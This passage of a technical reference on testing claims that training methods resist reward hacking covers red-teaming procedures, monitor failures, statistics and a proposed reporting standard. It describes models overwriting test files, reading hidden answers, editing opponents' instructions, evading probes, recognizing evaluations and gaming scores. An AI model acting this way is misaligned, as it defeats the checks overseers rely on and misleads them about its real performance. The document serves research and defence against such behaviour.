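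MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the coding task, the model could still write a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. In Wong and colleagues' environment, the model replaces the tests within its one answer, so MONA has no later rewards to remove and would be equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning. Even in a long coding task, a single command may be enough to overwrite a test file. Whether MONA reinforces that command depends on whether the overseer objects to it, so the problem of monitors that miss hacks applies here too.

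Shorter steps are easier to judge, but they leave more of the planning to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with perfect approval, MONA finds a policy that is optimal under the environment's reward. If approval is based on the results an expert would be expected to get, the trained policy does at least as well as the expert. But MONA would probably not discover a strategy like AlphaGo's Move 37, which baffled the best human Go players. Farquhar and colleagues present the method as preparation for models whose plans people can't follow, and do not recommend it for current systems.

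The only later test covered here is a small one, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), which replaced the perfect approval with approval from simple trained classifiers. The first two rows of the table come from data the original team released, so they confirm the team's figures without repeating the training.

| Training | Runs with the hack | Runs with the intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
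| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of resistance, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to hack. Heath's runs were also short, with at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original, and most used one seed. The learned approval was the classifiers' predicted probability of the intended behavior minus their predicted probability of the hack. Training the classifiers required examples of the hack, whereas MONA's main attraction is that the overseer does not have to recognize one.

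## How to red-team an optimizer

MONA's proof does not cover single-step hacks, and the other guarantees also have gaps, so testers still have to check most resistance claims by experiment. Red-teaming a system means deliberately attacking it to find its weaknesses before they cause harm. For a training method, that means searching for conditions in which the optimizer reinforces hacks despite the method.

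The procedure below is this reference's own proposal. It fits into the game for training methods described earlier.

1. Reproduce the developer's result with the developer's settings. Add any missing comparison, such as an unprotected run or a loophole-free baseline.
2. Change one variable at a time, with about three seeds per condition, and look for more hacking or less honest improvement.
3. Combine the most damaging changes, and write down in advance what will count as a failed run.
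4. Repeat that condition with at least ten new seeds, and again with a kind of loophole that played no part in the search.

### Variables that have changed a verdict

Each change in this list has altered the conclusion of at least one experiment.

- Train for longer. A 400-step test would have passed Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned mathematics checker, which the policy learned to fool only after about step 450. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) suggests a useful default: to over-optimize a policy, it trains for three times as many steps as gave the best real performance.
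- Draw more samples. In Gao and colleagues' riddle experiment, the proxy picked a correct answer from 10 samples and a muddled one from 100.
- Change the model. After the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in *Countdown-Code*, Qwen3-8B hacked more than 96% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B hardly at all.
- Make the loophole easier to find. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, let models play ten games of Wordle in a row with the answer hidden in a file. Models often played several games before they first opened the file, and then almost always did so again. A one-game test would have missed much of this.
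- Change the type and number of loopholes. In the same study, GPT-5.4 mini never read a hidden answer but exploited a bug in the game's code in 40% of runs. The number matters too, since inoculation prompting matched GRAFT only when half of the puzzles had no loophole.
- Change the difficulty of the task. Wong and colleagues saw hacking in every unprotected run on hard coding problems but in only 60% of runs on easy ones, where it also began about 70 steps later on average.
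- Introduce errors into the method's own components. MONA prevented hacking in the loan task until Farquhar and colleagues let the approval depend on the outcome.
- Use new seeds. When Wong and colleagues reran the three seeds that had supplied their specialized probe's training data, the policy's internal activity did not shift to evade the probe. In seven runs with new seeds, the activity shifted about as much as it had with a general-purpose probe, although hacking stayed low.

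Testing every combination would take too many runs. *SimHack* (2026) describes a low-compute simulation, run before reinforcement learning starts, that predicts when hacking will become detectable. The simulation correctly ranked training setups that differed in model size, number of samples, learning rate or prompt order. A tester could use it to choose which conditions to run in full.

Longer training can also damage a method in ways that the hack rate does not show. Ustaomeroglu and Qu built a monitor that reads the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI (*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, November 2026). They prepared it before the model had learned to hack, using examples written by another model. When they deducted reward for flagged text, hacking stayed near zero with all three seeds for 720 steps, twice the length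 of the original training, and the monitor still recognized nearly all of a fixed set of known hacks. They also tried adding the monitor's score directly to the training loss, and by step 720 the monitor no longer flagged those hacks. A tester should therefore check the monitor on known hacks at the end of every long run.

### Hacks that never appear

A training run without reward hacking may only mean that the policy never found the loophole, just as an attack on an image classifier can fail because the defence hides the gradient.

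EleutherAI had this problem with Qwen 3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. The researchers tried single attempts, repeated attempts with feedback, different mixes of exploits and different training settings. Hacking still increased very slowly, and many of the apparent hacks were honest programs with bugs that weak tests had missed.

The researchers then fine-tuned larger models on 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 new types. When the prompt asked for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems and Qwen less than 5%. A developer who tested a method only on Qwen 3 could have credited the method with a low hack rate that was due to the model.

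A hack can also be too rare for a small experiment to find. Suppose the policy hacks once in a million answers. A run of 102,400 answers, as in Wong and colleagues' coding experiments, has a 90% chance of never producing the hack, and ten such runs have a 36% chance of never producing it. A developer who later trains on ten million answers should expect about ten hacks, and an update can reinforce each one. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) likewise argues that reward hacking depends on the dynamics of training as well as on flaws in the reward.

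The usual remedy is to start from a policy that has already learned to exploit the loophole, for example one fine-tuned on a few hacks. In *Countdown-Code*, fewer than 200 cheating solutions changed the result for some models. Such a policy may look harmless at first. After that fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B cheated on only 3% of ordinary programming problems, but reinforcement learning on the puzzles raised this to 17%.

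One objection to priming is that the claim may not cover primed models. Priming also puts some methods, such as a KL penalty, at a greater disadvantage than others. If the starting model hacks one time in 10,000, a policy that always hacks has a KL divergence from it of log 10,000, or 9.2. If priming raises the starting rate to one in ten, the divergence is 2.3, so the penalty for always hacking is a quarter as large.

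A tester can report results separately for several starting hack rates, such as 0%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. Each starting rate needs its own unprotected run and loophole-free baseline. A method that fails only at 10% may still be useful against loopholes that the model rarely finds.

Testers can also estimate the probability of a rare hack without training the model to produce it. In work on early signs of hacking, EleutherAI fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits and had the copy write reasoning that might lead to them. The original model then continued from that reasoning, and the researchers corrected for how unlikely that model was to write the reasoning itself. Early in training, this method underestimated the real rate by orders of magnitude, so a low estimate is not evidence of safety.

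### Tools for finding flaws in a reward

If the reward comes from a learned model, a tester can search that model for flaws before training a policy. *Reward Under Attack* did this for process reward models, which score the steps of a mathematical solution, in three stages:

1. Edit existing solutions. Harmless rewording should leave the reward unchanged, and added errors should lower it. The models passed the rewording test but missed some of the errors.
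2. Search for a string of up to 100 tokens that raises the reward when inserted into a wrong solution. The search follows the reward model's gradient.
3. Train a policy on the reward with GRPO and compare its reward with its real accuracy.

The table shows the average reward for eight wrong solutions not used in the search, with and without the added string, followed by the training results.

| Reward model | Without the string | With 100 tokens | After training a policy |
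|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.31 | 0.92 | reward above 0.8, accuracy at most 4% |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 0.32 | 0.38 | not tested |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.29 | 0.25 | reward 1.0, accuracy 0% |

The Qwen reward model looked the most robust until the researchers trained a policy against it. Within 100 training steps, the policy learned to write a single sentence promising to solve the problem step by step, and then stop. This worked because the reward model checks for wrong steps, and the answer contained none.

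With the small Skywork model, the policy's average reward on new problems rose from 0.25 to 0.64. The researchers then reworded its answers without changing the mathematics, and the reward fell to 0.47. About 43% of the gain therefore came from style.

Other tools train a policy to search for flaws. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* presents Adv-RM, which trains a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to write answers that the target reward model scores highly but a second reward model does not. The targets included three leading reward models with 27 to 340 billion parameters, and the reported success rates range from 93% to 100%. Adv-RM uses the second model's score as a proxy for the true score, so it misses any flaw that both models share.

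*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes training two models against each other. A "Hacker" policy earns reward for high scores from a fixed reward model but loses some of it when an "Auditor" detects an exploit. The Auditor monitors the reward model's internal activity and keeps learning from the Hacker's new answers. The developer then freezes the Auditor and uses it to reduce the reward for suspicious answers while training the real policy.

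On coding problems, Llama 3.1 8B gamed the tests 3.8% of the time before reinforcement learning, 56.9% after ordinary training, 36.4% with Adv-RM and 18.4% with the Auditor. It also solved slightly more problems with the Auditor than without it, but it still gamed the tests almost five times as often as before training. Beigi and colleagues assume a frozen Auditor will keep working because ordinary training exploits the reward less aggressively than the Hacker did. Training the real policy several times as long would test that assumption. They also found that a Hacker trained only to game code became 22.5% more sycophantic, so a tester should measure other kinds of hack besides the planted one.

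Hacks are easier to count when the tester has planted the loopholes. Roth and colleagues put each of their 21 text games inside a simulated file system containing a loophole: a hidden solution, a bug in the game's code, or a file that lets the model read or change its opponent's instructions. A program records every use of a planted loophole, so the count does not depend on a language-model judge. How often a model used one kind of loophole did not predict how often it used another. For example, GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of runs but edited them in only 5.7%.

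The automatic count misses any hack that the designers did not plant, and it counts opening the solution file as a hack even if the model doesn't use the answer. Roth and colleagues tested finished models, so testing a claim that a training method resists reward hacking would still require training policies in these environments.

### Sanity checks

A few checks can catch a broken attack before anyone mistakes it for a successful defence.

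- The unprotected run must hack. Otherwise the tester should change the model, the task or the starting point before testing the method.
- More optimization should not make the attack weaker. In *Reward Under Attack*, the solutions used for the search averaged 0.66 from the Qwen reward model before any tokens were added, and 0.44 with the best 100-token string. The paper concludes that this model resists such attacks. But a search that does worse than leaving the solutions alone is failing as a search, and the trained policy soon found a flaw. In reinforcement learning, hacking can also dip for a while, so the tester should compare the worst checkpoint so far instead of only the last one.
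- Hacking should return when the tester disables the part that is supposed to prevent it. When Ward and colleagues turned off GRAFT's routing, the hack rate rose to about 22%, still well below the rate of more than 50% with no intervention. Routing therefore does not explain the whole reduction.
- A person should read a sample of the counted hacks, because some may be honest mistakes, as EleutherAI found.

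### How much clean runs show

Suppose a method fails in a share f of training runs. The chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − f)^n. The 95% upper limit on f is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean runs, with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

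The three clean runs with Wong and colleagues' first probe could therefore have come from a method that fails more often than it works. In ten runs, a single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 26% to 39%. These limits apply only to new seeds under the same conditions, so even 299 clean runs with one loophole don't establish a limit for another.

Comparing the averages of two methods also takes many runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calculates that a developer needs about 16 seeds per method to establish a difference of 5 percentage points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. The formula behind such figures is

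n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (σ/Δ)²

where Δ is the difference to detect and σ is the standard deviation between seeds. The two constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The guide's numbers fit a σ of about 5 points. Hack rates can vary much more, because many runs end either near zero or with almost constant hacking. If half of the runs end at 0% and half at 80%, σ is 40 points, and detecting a difference of 20 points takes about 63 runs per method.

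### AI agents as researchers

AI agents can now do much of the work of designing and running such experiments. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, including reward hacking, in small open models. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

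The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven problems for which the researchers had made proposals, and took 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. A researcher cost $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, plus computing.

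Agents could search for attacks in the same way, with the tester's advantage as their score. Compute would then be the main limit. In 48 hours, one GPU can complete 96 half-hour experiments but only about 16 three-hour training runs. Even so, surviving only a few attacks by people is now weak evidence that a method resists reward hacking, because a much larger search has become feasible.

When a search is easy to run, it is also easier to select a method that was merely lucky. Chen and colleagues point out that their winning score is the best of about 150 and therefore too high. If 150 equally good methods are each scored with a random error of 3 points, the top one will typically look about 8 points better than it is. The problem is worse with few seeds. Suppose 150 useless methods each let the model hack in half of all runs. If a developer tests each method with three seeds, about 19 will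 show no hacking.

Chen and colleagues guarded against this by keeping one benchmark hidden from the agents. On all ten problems, the top method also improved its score on that benchmark. When the agents optimized a single benchmark instead of several, the results did not generalize. A monitor also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score by chance. The final test of a selected method therefore needs seeds and loopholes that neither the agents nor the developer used in the search.

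The experiments show that agents can make a finished model score better on tests of reward hacking. They did not test whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, and they do not show that a method withstands an optimizer that rewards hacks.

### Models that aim at the grader

A model can also get a good result because it has learned what graders reward. If the grader rewards honest work, a model that optimizes for the grader's approval behaves exactly like one that optimizes for doing the task.

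Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what a model believes:

1. They write thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, which imply that the grader rewards one behavior while the developer's leadership prefers the opposite.
2. They fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents and another on a set with the two preferences swapped.
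3. They give both copies the same tasks. The more their behavior differs in the grader's favor, the more it depends on beliefs about the grader.

This method was applied to versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but had to break that promise to finish the work. A version from late in training broke it 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Training gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to hack also raised its average shift towards whatever the documents said the grader rewarded, from 33 to 86 percentage points.

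The documents can have side effects. Both sets made the earlier version keep its promise more often, probably because they drew attention to honesty. But the large gap in the later version is still hard to explain unless that version is somewhat sensitive to the grader.

A training method that penalizes hacks could teach a model what the grader checks without making it less willing to hack elsewhere. The model would then rarely hack in any test with a similar grader. A tester can check for this by repeating the evaluation while varying what the model is told about grading, or by using Højmark and colleagues' method on both the protected model and the loophole-free baseline.

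Models may also recognize that they are being evaluated. Højmark and colleagues give selected examples in which a model treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test. In one, GPT-5.5 then wrote code in the style the user preferred. The examples do not show how often this happens, but the possibility is one reason the researchers put the beliefs into training documents instead of the prompt. peralice's experiment with Fable 5.2 suggests that the effect can be large. Testers should vary cues that might reveal the test and report the highest hack rate as well as the average.

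### An attack plan for GRAFT

GRAFT is a good target for the full procedure because its code is public and outsiders have tested it only in supervised fine-tuning. Ward and colleagues set no numerical limits, so the plan needs a precise version of their claim. A reasonable version would cover Qwen3-8B on the Countdown-Code puzzles, with a monitor that misses some kinds of hack. After the forget set is deleted, the model should hack at most 5 percentage points more often than the loophole-free baseline and keep at least 80% of the baseline's honest improvement.

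The tester should first repeat the published experiment with the missing loophole-free baseline, and run the penalty at GRAFT's learning rate as well as its own. The attacks then change one condition each:

1. Reverse the monitor's blind spot. The tester should make it miss tests that always pass, the most common hack before reinforcement learning (2.0% of answers), and catch answers that delete the rule about the numbers (1.6%) or substitute an easier puzzle (0.8%). A similar reversal in one of the small environments led to a hack rate of about 60%.
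2. Make the detected hacks unavailable on 50%, 90% and then all of the puzzles. If GRAFT works because detected hacks leave the policy little to gain from others, undetected hacks should now spread.
3. Make the two kinds of hack less alike. The monitor could catch edited tests and miss a planted answer file of the type Roth and colleagues use. This would test how far the forget set's learning carries over.
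4. Add false alarms on 10% and then 50% of honest answers. Each falsely flagged answer trains only neurons that the developer will delete, so this attack targets usefulness. The rates are realistic, since one successful monitor in Wong and colleagues' medical environment flagged 48% of the answers that were not hacks.
5. Plant a loophole in 1% and then 10% of the anchor problems. Any hack learned there goes straight into the released model.
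6. Train for 800 steps instead of 200. Ward and colleagues suspect that the anchor environment would become essential in longer runs.
7. Sample 64 answers per puzzle instead of 16, which gives rare hacks more chances to appear.
8. Start from a model that already uses an undetected hack in 10% of its answers. GRAFT freezes the original model, so deleting the forget set cannot remove a hack that was there from the start. The loophole-free baseline must therefore begin from the same primed model, and only an increase over that baseline counts against GRAFT.

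All of these attacks should use the added neurons that Ward and colleagues describe. They also tried LoRA, a common way of training a small number of extra parameters, but it separated the behaviors less well. A LoRA version of GRAFT would need its own claim and tests.

Running the 12 listed conditions with three seeds each for GRAFT, an unprotected run and the loophole-free baseline requires 108 runs. At about three hours per run, the search would take 324 GPU-hours, or less than two days on eight GPUs, plus extra time for the longer runs and larger samples. Repeating the worst condition with ten new seeds per version would add about 90 GPU-hours. If GRAFT passes everything, 59 clean runs in the hardest condition would support a claim that it fails less than 5% of the time there, and would take about 177 GPU-hours.

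If GRAFT fails only when loopholes are planted in the anchor environment, developers could still use it wherever they have a trusted anchor environment. Failure after the monitor's blind spot is reversed would be more serious, because developers would have to know which hacks the monitor misses before relying on the method.

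## What a resistance claim should report

GRAFT's developers set no limits, so the attack plan for it had to start with invented ones. A shared reporting standard would spare testers from having to invent limits. Researchers who study defences for image classifiers wrote one in 2019, and much of it also applies to training methods.

### The 2019 checklist

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives a checklist of common mistakes in evaluations of image defences. Checking for each one would have exposed the flaw in several evaluations that turned out to be wrong. It also warns that a useless defence could pass every item, and that some of the strongest defences do not. The standard proposed below has the same limits.

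The general advice applies here unchanged. Developers should state the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. Otherwise, either no experiment can refute the claim or almost any experiment can. An attack that exceeds the stated limits may be worth publishing, but it does not refute the claim. Developers should also report accuracy without an attack, describe every attack with its settings, and release their code and trained models so that testers don't have to rebuild the method. The researchers who tested the ICLR 2018 defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

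Other items on the checklist need changing. An image defence names a limit on changes to pixels, but a resistance claim has to name a class of loopholes and a training budget. The checklist advises against limiting an attacker's computing steps, since hardly any attacker can run 100 steps but not 1,000. A training budget is a fairer limit because the developer decides when training stops. However, a developer who trains for 4,000 steps can't rely on a claim that covers only 400.

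The checklist counts a classifier as failing on an image if any attack fools it there. Suppose two attacks each fool a classifier on half of the images, but on different halves. Accuracy is 50% under each attack alone, but 0% by the checklist's count. Similarly, a training method fails in an environment if any tested condition covered by the claim leads to hacking there.

Developers may keep information secret if they can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. A monitor's parameters meet neither condition, because replacing the monitor may require new training data and each penalty gives the policy information about what the monitor catches. Test problems are better to keep secret, provided the policy never trains on them.

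Most of the advice about gradients no longer applies, because a tester of training methods changes the training conditions and not the pixels.

### The proposed standard

The standard in the table is this reference's own proposal, but its two levels follow *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models. STREAM requires developers to state which safeguards were active and whether testers tried to bypass them. For full credit, developers must also describe how rigorous those attempts were.

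| Item | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Loopholes | The class covered and the rule for counting a hack | Separate counts of failed hacks and of correct answers that also use the loophole |
| Access | Everything the method uses, such as labels, internal activity or examples of the hack | Results with each kind of access removed |
| Budget | Starting model, training steps and number of answers | Results after twice as many steps |
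| Comparisons | An unprotected run and a loophole-free baseline | The same comparisons for several starting hack rates |
| Outcomes | The final hack rate of every run | The full training curve of every run |
| True score | How the developer measured it | A measurement by outsiders, with human checks |
| Task performance | The share of honest improvement that survives | The same figure on other kinds of task |
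| Attacks | Every attack tried, including those that failed | The people, agents and computing time spent on the search |
| Release | Code and environments | Trained models and samples of their answers |

The rule for counting hacks can change the headline figure. In December 2025, unprotected Qwen3-4B models hacked in about 79% of their answers, under a rule that counted an answer as a hack only if it failed the real tests. Another 14% replaced the tests but also solved the problem, so counting those too would have given 93%. *BenchShield* (2026) notes that benchmarks also differ in whether they count failed exploits, minor rule-breaking and honest solutions that follow an abandoned exploit.

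Thaman sets out a scope that others could copy. It lists what the agent can read, run and write, and excludes the question of whether models behave differently when they know they are being evaluated. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) also excludes cases where a developer deliberately gives the agent the answers.

The standard includes reporting every run because averages can mislead. In the December experiments, the hack rate with one simulated monitor averaged 15%, but most runs in that study ended either with hacking fully suppressed or with a rate of 40% to 60%.

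The source of the true score matters because a policy can learn to exploit it. In Wong and colleagues' medical environment, the same Qwen model computed the reward and judged whether answers agreed with the physician's. In a blinded check, people agreed with the model's verdicts on 48 of 50 answers. A developer seeking full credit would repeat this check on answers from the end of training, when the policy has had time to learn the judge's mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) calls current methods of measuring reward hacking underdeveloped, partly because many rely on language models to inspect an agent's reasoning afterwards.

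Wu and Tang measure hacking with the tests open to editing and coding ability with the tests locked, so a model cannot raise its coding score by replacing the tests.

*hacktrace* (2026) is a good example of reporting gains, losses and failures together. Its experiments trained Qwen3-8B for 120 steps with penalties from several monitors. With the best monitor, the policy cheated in 1.5% of the answers that passed the visible tests, and 30.8% of all attempts passed honestly. With a rival monitor, the honest pass rate was slightly higher, at 32.8%, but the cheating rate was also higher, by about 2.5 percentage points (interval 0.8 to 4.3). The paper also reports that the policy evaded a monitor based on word frequencies.

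### Levels of evidence

A reader also needs to know how hard anyone has tried to refute a claim. The levels below, also this reference's proposal, specify how to word a claim based on the attacks it has been tested against.

| Level | What has happened | Wording the claim may use |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Demonstration | The developer compared the method with an unprotected run and a loophole-free baseline | "The model did not learn this hack in n runs." |
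| 2. Adaptive attack by the developer | The developer searched for failures with a stated budget | "Our best attack raised the hack rate x points above the baseline." |
| 3. Attack by outsiders | People with no stake in the method attacked it with full access | "The method resisted these outside attacks, within these limits." |
| 4. Public challenge | Anyone could attack for at least a year, and several capable teams did | "No public attack has exceeded x points since this date." |
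| 5. Proof with tested assumptions | Experts checked the proof, and testers tried to violate its assumptions | "If these assumptions hold, no attack within these limits can exceed x points." |

Developers should reserve "resists" for claims at level 3 or above and "prevents" for claims at level 5 or above. Any sentence that uses "prevents" should also state the assumptions behind the claim.

A public challenge is only informative if people take part. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) repeats Schneier's caveat that open-source code improves security only if people study it. Organizers should therefore publish the number of serious attempts and roughly how much compute each used.

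A proof does not replace attacks, since OCB2 had a published proof for 14 years before anyone noticed that it did not apply. Developers with a proof should also state which of the first four levels their working code has reached.

When an attack succeeds, later reports should cite its result instead of the developer's figure. The 2019 checklist applies this rule to image defences. If a paper claims 99% accuracy and a later attack reduces it to 80%, subsequent papers should cite 80%.

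### A loose claim made precise

*Steering RL Training*, the December 2025 write-up of the first probe experiments, called the probe "highly effective" when used as a penalty. The write-up supplies the details behind that phrase, but people who repeat it may leave them out. A version that meets most of the standard would read:

> With a probe penalty, Qwen3-4B did not learn to replace its tests in any of three training runs on 992 programming problems. Each run lasted 200 steps (51,200 answers) and produced at most three hacks, meaning answers that replaced the tests, passed their own version and failed the real ones. The probe was trained on examples of this hack and two similar ones, and each flag reduced the reward by as much as a correct answer added. Without the penalty, the model learned to hack in every run and ended with a hack rate of about 79%. Without the loophole, the rate stayed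 near 0%. The developers did not search for conditions in which the penalty fails. Three runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% per run.

A complete version would also report the share of problems solved in three cases: before training, with the penalty, and in the loophole-free baseline. The claim is at level 1.

This version is consistent with the failure reported in November 2026, because that probe was trained on other kinds of data. But a reader could easily have taken "highly effective" to mean that probe penalties work in general, and the failure refutes that claim.

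### What an attack costs

The environment with replaceable tests shows that outsiders can afford to attack claims about small models. According to a funding request on Manifund, a site where donors support projects, computing for the December study cost $7,909, of which $7,025 went to rented GPUs and $884 to the Claude judge. A run with a probe took 3.5 hours on five H200 GPUs and cost about $60.

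The November runs took 8 to 12 GPU-hours each. At the December price, confirmation runs with ten seeds each for a protected version, an unprotected version and a loophole-free baseline would cost about $800 to $1,200. A search of 108 runs, the number planned for GRAFT, would cost about $3,000 to $4,400. Together, the search and confirmation runs would cost less than the original study, not counting the testers' time or fees for an outside judge.

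Other people have reproduced the basic effect. Michael Clark, who uses the code, wrote on the Manifund page that it replicates. Wu and Tang used a very similar setup, with the same reward values and a replaceable test function, and both models they studied learned to hack with all five seeds. But another user of the original code reported almost no hacking in an unprotected run. These results concern the unprotected model, so they do not confirm that any protection works.

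Developers of frontier models may be unable to afford to repeat their training runs, in which case they should claim less. One clean run is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%, so a developer with only one should say that this run was clean and use smaller experiments to support any broader claim.

Outsiders can also work on replicas. Golechha and colleagues released an environment based on Anthropic's reward-hacking experiments, along with a version of GPT-OSS-20B that had learned to hack in it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu used both to test their monitor without access to Anthropic's systems.

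Small models may not predict what large ones will do. The best evidence that they can comes from *SimHack*, which drew on 325 training runs and about 9,000 GPU-hours. The researchers fitted a simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict when a 4-billion-parameter model would begin hacking in at least half of its answers. The typical error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate based on five real runs of the larger model. But both models were from the Qwen3 family and trained on problems from the same pool, and a frontier model is much larger than either. Predicting when hacking starts is also different from predicting whether a protection will hold.

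A failure in a small model is still useful evidence, because the developer then has to explain why a larger one would be safer. Sometimes there may be a good explanation. More capable judges held up better in the November experiments, so a method that fails with a weak judge may work with a strong one. Developers could test several model sizes and keep the largest out of the design process. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) similarly tests repaired graders against stronger agents that played no part in the repairs.

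### Who would attack, and why

Even an attack that takes few resources needs someone who wants to carry it out. According to the 2019 checklist, only one paper re-tested earlier image defences for every ten that proposed new ones. Security researchers have better incentives. Hall and colleagues write that papers reporting attacks were once controversial but became common at security conferences. The best ones also explain how to fix the flaw or avoid it in future designs.

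Machine-learning conferences could encourage re-evaluations by reserving space for them, including those in which the method holds up. The AES contest worked because designers had an incentive to attack their rivals' ciphers, and a competition for training methods could copy that incentive. The organizers would supply the environments and compute, run the training, and rank each method by its worst result under any other team's attack.

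Companies already run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. A bounty for refuting a resistance claim should at least cover the cost of a serious attempt. A $10,000 prize would pay for roughly two attacks of the kind priced above, though most people who try will not win it.

Developers can also search for flaws themselves. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that its developers' hacking agent found many routes that they had not seen in training and that their existing cleanup did not cover. In one published example, an agent installed another release of the software it was supposed to repair, then read that release's source code.

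An automated attacker can hack its own reward, so someone has to check its successes. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), an attacker trained by reinforcement learning was supposed to make a model produce a chosen text. Against one defence, it learned to repeat a string so many times that the model echoed it.

### Disclosure and secrecy

If developers already rely on a method, testers should report problems to the developer privately, allow time for a fix, and then publish, a process security researchers call coordinated disclosure. Agreeing on a publication date in advance would avoid the problem with the December 2026 joint statement on cryptography, whose claims outsiders still cannot check. Hall and colleagues warn that unclear and inconsistent company policies leave AI researchers at risk, so developers should also promise in writing not to punish people who test their methods in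 good faith.

AI companies cannot publish everything. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a design can make its flaws harder to find, but they object to relying on secrecy as the main protection. A company could keep its largest model and its training data private while releasing the method, along with a small model and an environment that show the same effect. Selected outsiders could test the full system under a confidentiality agreement. The level of evidence would then apply only to the version each group of testers had attacked.

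Even a short public account can be useful. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that the model's developers graded software patches in a separate environment, removed later versions of the code, and gave no reward when a judge found a successful hack. To support a resistance claim, a developer would also report hack rates with and without each measure.

### Arguments about the security approach

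Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) argue for applying lessons from computer security to AI safety in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* They say that new attacks on language models take far less effort to develop than new defences, so developers who patch one attack at a time will keep losing.

Reward hacking has been compared to a weakness in internet routing. Each network announces which destinations it can reach, and a dishonest operator can attract other people's traffic by announcing false routes. Cryptography can make such routes much harder to forge. The comparison is only partly convincing, because no similar check can establish that a model's medical advice is good.

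Their example of memory errors is more useful. Errors in C or C++ programs can let an attacker overwrite memory, and decades of defences have not stopped such attacks. Languages such as Rust and Python largely prevent these errors. Similarly, grading code in a separate environment stops a model from overwriting the tests, however strongly training rewards the attempt. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting access to the tests is generally simpler than their own method. Developers who demonstrate a method on a loophole they could have closed should therefore say that the loophole stands in for unknown ones.

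Williams-King and colleagues also recommend formal methods wherever failure could be catastrophic. These methods use mathematics to verify that a system meets its specification. High reliability is expensive, and they cite a 400,000-line NASA program that costs about $30 million a year to maintain with about four errors in total. At the usual rate for professional software, it would have at least 6,000. But formal methods require a precise specification, and reward hacking often occurs because nobody could write one for the task.

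This strict standard still allows developers to report partial reductions, so it need not discourage imperfect methods that are useful. A method that cuts the hack rate from 80% to 10%, for example, can be valuable as one of several layers of protection. But developers should not assume that the layers fail independently. Two monitors that each miss 10% of hacks will together miss 1% if their errors are unrelated, but 10% if they miss the same hacks. In the November experiments, policies trained against one judge also became harder for three other judges to catch. Developers who present a method as an extra layer should therefore report the hack rate with the other layers alone and with the new one added.
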